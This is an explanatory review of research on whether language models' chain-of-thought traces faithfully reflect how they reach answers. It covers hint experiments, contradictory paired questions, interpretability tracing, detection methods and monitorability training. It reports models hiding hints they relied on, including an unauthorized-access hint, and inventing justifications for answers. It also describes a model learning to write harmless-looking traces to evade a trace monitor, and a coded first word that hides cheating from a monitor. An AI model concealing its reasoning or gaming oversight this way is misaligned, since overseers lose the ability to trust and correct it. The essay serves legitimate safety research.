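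A trace's faithfulness is separate from its validity. A trace is valid if its steps establish the answer. The model that already had 7 wrote a valid trace that wasn't faithful. If a model miscalculates, writes the mistake down and answers accordingly, its trace is faithful but invalid. Reinforcement learning on final answers guarantees neither property. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that such training favours traces that help produce correct answers, whether or not they validly derive them. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) want benchmarks to score both properties, because a correct answer alone doesn't show how the model found it.

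### Planted hints

Much of the evidence against faithfulness comes from experiments that add a cue to the prompt. If the cue changes the answer but doesn't appear in the written steps, the steps are missing an important influence on the answer.

In one 2023 test, Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, never mentioned the ordering, and justified the resulting wrong answers in detail. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

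The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains the logic of the experiment, which compares similar cases that differ in the cue. None of the traces mention the cue, so the comparison holds the trace constant, but only very roughly, because traces that argue for different answers also differ in their steps. A changed answer then counts against the simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the trace.

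In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint experiments on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message in which the model read that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, was given the answer, and was left to decide whether to use it.

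When their answers depended on a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the class of hints that included the unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Chen's group noticed that the models seldom used these unfaithful traces to reach their answers. They guessed that training on harder problems would make a model use its trace more and therefore mention hints more often. To test this, they trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming, rewarding correct results. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU questions and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

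In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them in over 99% of cases, but in most set-ups it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. For example, when asked which food or condition raises the risk of cancer, a model might argue at length for fish because a hint pointed to fish, without mentioning the hint.

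An outside replication in 2026 tried similar hints on thirty models and couldn't reproduce these rates for R1. All thirty models sometimes switched to wrong hinted answers, but R1 did so much less often than Chen's group had found and appeared far more faithful. Part of the difference probably came from the language model that judged whether a trace had mentioned and used the hint. With a judge from the time of the original experiment, the result for R1 came close to the published one.

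All thirty models also appeared more faithful when the hint was wrong than when it was right, typically by 34 percentage points. When the hint is right, the model may have solved the problem without using the hint, so it would have no use of the hint to report. Removing questions that a model sometimes got right without the hint reduced the typical gap to 19 points.

### The same question asked both ways

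Real prompts seldom contain a planted answer, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", in which the correct answer to one is yes and to the other is no. Each model answered each question ten times, writing out its reasoning.

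The first question in one pair was whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the two are in different hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. The second question was whether the salt flat lies south of the river. The model wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, and in one trace it wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

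Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, and the errors had to go in that direction.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
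| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

The reasoning models do much better than their ordinary counterparts. But the lowest figure, which represents two pairs, is partly due to caution. Claude gave at least one answer of "unknown" on 27.1% of the questions with the small thinking budget and on 6.5% with the large one. With the large budget, it sometimes invented reasons for a yes or no where it had previously declined to answer.

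The percentages also don't measure how many traces are unfaithful. The conditions catch only strong and consistent contradictions, so they miss a model that follows a hidden preference on both questions without contradicting itself. Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that a new wording might lead a model to recall different facts and so reach a different answer, which would be inconsistent but faithful. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the network's internal vectors before the reasoning began.

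Their other test is harder to explain away. They collected correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for university students, and looked for clearly illogical steps that the model presented as sound. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking tried a single example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The solution contains no such examination, so it seems to fail even the mildest standard. Such shortcuts occurred in 18.8% of the model's correct solutions without thinking and 4.4% with thinking. They occurred in 3.7% of correct solutions from DeepSeek V3 and 1.2% from DeepSeek R1.

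Arcuschin and colleagues had Claude (with thinking turned off) and R1 judge their own shortcuts in a separate conversation. Each model found a clearly illogical step in all of its flagged solutions. This makes it less convincing to explain the shortcuts as accidental mistakes, although a model can recognise on review a mistake it missed while writing.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Behavioural tests can't establish whether the written steps match the model's internal process, because nobody knows what that process was. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mapped some of this computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku by identifying active concepts in the network and following how they influenced each other.

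To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the result, roughly by adding a number near 36 to one near 60. The other worked out the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but had to learn to do addition on its own during training. Its explanation therefore need not match its method. However, the model gave this explanation after its answer, so it wasn't a chain of thought. The example shows that a model can be unable to report accurately how it computed an answer, but not whether its written steps are accurate when it needs them to reach the answer.

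The same research also examined steps written on the way to an answer. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as its text implied. In another that required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. When the user suggested that the final answer to this problem was 4, the model worked backwards from that number. The answer was five times the cosine, so the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

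The method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so the model could have done the missing calculation in a part the method did not capture. The evidence for backwards reasoning is stronger, because the researchers traced how the suggested answer led to the 0.8.

### Parallel computation and sequential text

Barez and colleagues argue that such mismatches follow from the design of transformers. To divide 24 by 3, a network may at the same time recall the answer, identify 24 as a multiple of 8 and carry out a division. Because a trace gives one line of reasoning, they conclude that it can capture at most one of the many routes that contributed to the answer.

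They object mainly to how people use traces. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 papers about chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 have a central claim that would fail if traces didn't reflect the model's computation. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers had such a claim. The estimates depend on the classification method. The first version of the paper, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), put the overall figure at almost 25% and the figure for autonomous systems at 63%, compared with 38% in the later version.

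The argument from parallel computation is weaker than it seems, because text can describe things that happen together even though it comes one word at a time. "I estimated that the sum was around 95 and worked out separately that it ends in 5" is a good account of how Claude added 36 and 59. Barez and colleagues ask only for a simplified causal model, which this sentence would provide. However, nothing in ordinary training teaches a model to write such a sentence. A different training method might solve this serious problem, but it would not remove a limit built into the architecture.

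### Hints that work through the steps

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) give the most detailed reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that hint experiments wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. Any readable account of a network has to leave things out, and a trace that omits the hint may still describe steps the model used.

They first repeated the usual experiment on three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. By the standard measure, at least 80% of the traces were unfaithful. They then tested these traces in two other ways. The first test replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B with the professor hint, it changed in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, but for the other models it usually changed in fewer than 20%. The second test adjusted the model's weights so that it "unlearned" a single step,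 then checked whether its direct answer changed. At least half of the suitable traces from Llama-3.2-3B passed this test. But the test is generous, because a trace passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer.

Next they sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. If n traces follow the hint and c of them mention it, this chance is

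faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With the professor hint, it reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the other two types of hint, it hardly rose at all. Zaman and Srivastava read a rise as a sign of incompleteness and a flat line as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

That reading is doubtful, because the measure rises with k whenever a model sometimes mentions the hint. If each trace mentions it with probability 0.13, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A user normally sees one trace, and in this example 87% of traces leave the hint out. The rise does show that the model can report the hint, which is useful to anyone who can sample 16 traces.

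Their best evidence comes from separating two ways in which a hint can act. It can change the answer directly, or it can change the steps, which then change the answer. Suppose the hint is that the baker fills 8 bags:

direct effect = P(8 | question with hint, original trace) − P(8 | plain question, original trace)

indirect effect = P(8 | plain question, trace written under the hint) − P(8 | plain question, original trace)

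If the three probabilities are 15%, 5% and 60%, in the order they first appear, the direct effect is 10 percentage points and the indirect effect is 55. Most of the hint's influence would then pass through the written steps, even if they never mention the hint.

The professor hint had an indirect effect above zero for every model and task, even though the traces didn't mention it. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when metadata stated the answer, and generally smaller when black squares marked the correct options in the examples. Models can apparently skip the reasoning when a hint is blatant, while a subtle hint seems to affect the answer by changing the reasoning.

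These results show that a trace can influence the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. That doesn't make the trace a good explanation. A persuasive but biased argument also influences the answer, and a trace that names the hinted option would raise that option's probability whatever else it contained. The user who suggested 8 bags still wouldn't learn from the trace that the suggestion mattered. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of what models report. Their results also come from small models that hadn't been trained to reason at length.

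### Comparing the text with the network

By late 2026, researchers were trying to detect unfaithful traces by examining the network as well as the text. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called VERITAS, which uses a "lens" to estimate which words the vectors at any layer make the model more likely to write later.

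VERITAS starts with questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful trace. At each layer and stage of the trace, it averages the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two kinds and finds the words that best match that average. The words for faithful traces relate mostly to the context of the question and, towards the end, to checking, while those for unfaithful traces relate mostly to explaining and reporting. A simple classifier then scores a new trace by how strongly such words show up across layers and stages.

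The test used five data sets and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful traces and the accuracy on unfaithful traces, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, Qwen3 | Balanced accuracy, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the other methods for that model | 0.655 | 0.644 |
| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |

A language model that judged only the text averaged 0.575 on Qwen3, little better than guessing. This suggests that unfaithful traces read much like faithful ones.

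Even 0.75 is too low to rely on for a single trace. Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces are unfaithful, and the detector is right 75% of the time on both kinds. It catches 75 of the unfaithful traces but also flags 225 faithful ones, so three out of four flagged traces are faithful. The detector also learns from labels that someone else assigned. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that what counts as faithful in such benchmarks depends on particular tasks and set-ups, which limits how far the results apply to others.

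### Training traces to be more informative

If ordinary training doesn't make the written steps reflect the model's computation, a different training objective might. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* groups recent attempts into three kinds. Some strengthen the causal effect of the written steps on the answer. Others reward steps that let an observer predict the model's behaviour. Others change something and train the model based on whether it reacts as its written steps imply.

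The baker's problem shows how the last kind can work. If the trace subtracts the burnt rolls, changing their number from 4 to 12 should change the answer from 7 to 6. If the trace ignores the oven, changing its age should make no difference. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent with themselves. It proposes asking a model which factors were decisive, changing those factors in the prompt and comparing the model's new behaviour with what its reasoning implies. This comparison can serve as a test or as a training objective.

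Other researchers aim for monitorability, meaning that a reader can tell from the trace whether the output has some property of interest, such as cheating on a programming test. This is a more modest goal than faithfulness, because a trace can reveal the cheating and still misdescribe everything else. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves that the trace must share some information with the output,

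I(trace; output) > 0

but that this isn't sufficient. Suppose a model cheats half the time, and begins its trace with "Sure" when it is going to cheat and "Certainly" when it isn't. The first word then carries a full bit of information about the cheating, yet a monitor that doesn't know the code learns nothing. The paper calls this shortfall the information gap. A second source of error is a monitor that makes poor use of what it can extract. The paper's training objectives are designed to improve monitorability, and one approach in this line of work rewards the shared information directly, without needing labelled examples of misbehaviour.

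The choice of objective matters because some ways of training the trace backfire. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's reward depended partly on a monitor that read its trace. The model learned to write harmless-looking traces while still using the forbidden strategy. Zaman and Srivastava raise a milder worry that models trained to mention planted hints may learn to mention only hints.

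Rewarding correct answers alone sometimes makes traces easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) attributes this mostly to the model adopting narrower and more predictable patterns of reasoning. The gain was negligible when the training problems were too hard, and allowing longer contexts during training could reduce it even when performance improved. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that frontier models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. In the Anthropic experiments, however, traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. The two studies measured different things. A long trace gives a monitor more to examine, but it may be long because the model is justifying an answer it got from the hint.

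### Why easy questions are a special case

The depth account of chain of thought is consistent with many of these failures. A model that can answer in one pass doesn't need its written steps, and in that case training on final answers does nothing to make the steps match the computation. But to track cups through a long series of shuffles, an ordinary transformer has to pass its intermediate results through the text.

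Several findings agree with this, including Lanham and colleagues' finding that models relied less on the trace for easier sums. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites researchers at Google DeepMind and METR who observed in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites a proposal to treat a trace as an "externalized computational state", more like a notepad than a message to a reader. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Barez and colleagues accept that traces may play a larger causal role in complex tasks and call for research on which tasks those are.

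The depth account implies that necessary intermediate results pass through the text, but the reasons for choosing one step over another need not. For example, a user's remark can determine whether the model subtracts the burnt rolls, and that influence requires no serial depth. Traces on hard problems can therefore record the calculation well but reveal little about what biased it. The account also doesn't guarantee that people can read the results, since a model could in principle write them in a code.

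However, Chen's group found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports consistently lower monitorability on harder tasks. The first finding is easier to explain. A hint that gives the answer makes any question easy, because the model can copy the letter in a single pass. An obscure science question can also be hard because the model lacks a fact, in which case it needs the hint more than written steps. Difficulty is therefore a poor measure of how much a model needs its trace. A better measure is the gap between its accuracy with a trace and its accuracy when it answers directly.

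The second finding from the same study is more of a problem. Traces were often easier to monitor when attention from the answer to the trace was lower, the opposite of what we would expect if reliance made traces informative. Attention is only weak evidence of reliance, but the result still needs an explanation.

A cleaner test would use a clue that takes several steps to use. The prompt could state that the right option is the cup that ends up first after thirty shuffles. The experimenter would first confirm that the model can't use this clue when it answers directly, even with as many filler tokens as a trace would have. If the depth explanation is right, a model that follows the clue has to write out the arrangements of the cups, or something equivalent. The explanation would be wrong if the model regularly followed the clue while its trace discussed only the question, and kept doing so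 after another model had paraphrased the trace to remove any hidden code.

Networks trained on search logs from the wrong mazes are the closest to such a counterexample so far. However, they could also read back the path they were writing, and filler of the same length might have worked just as well.
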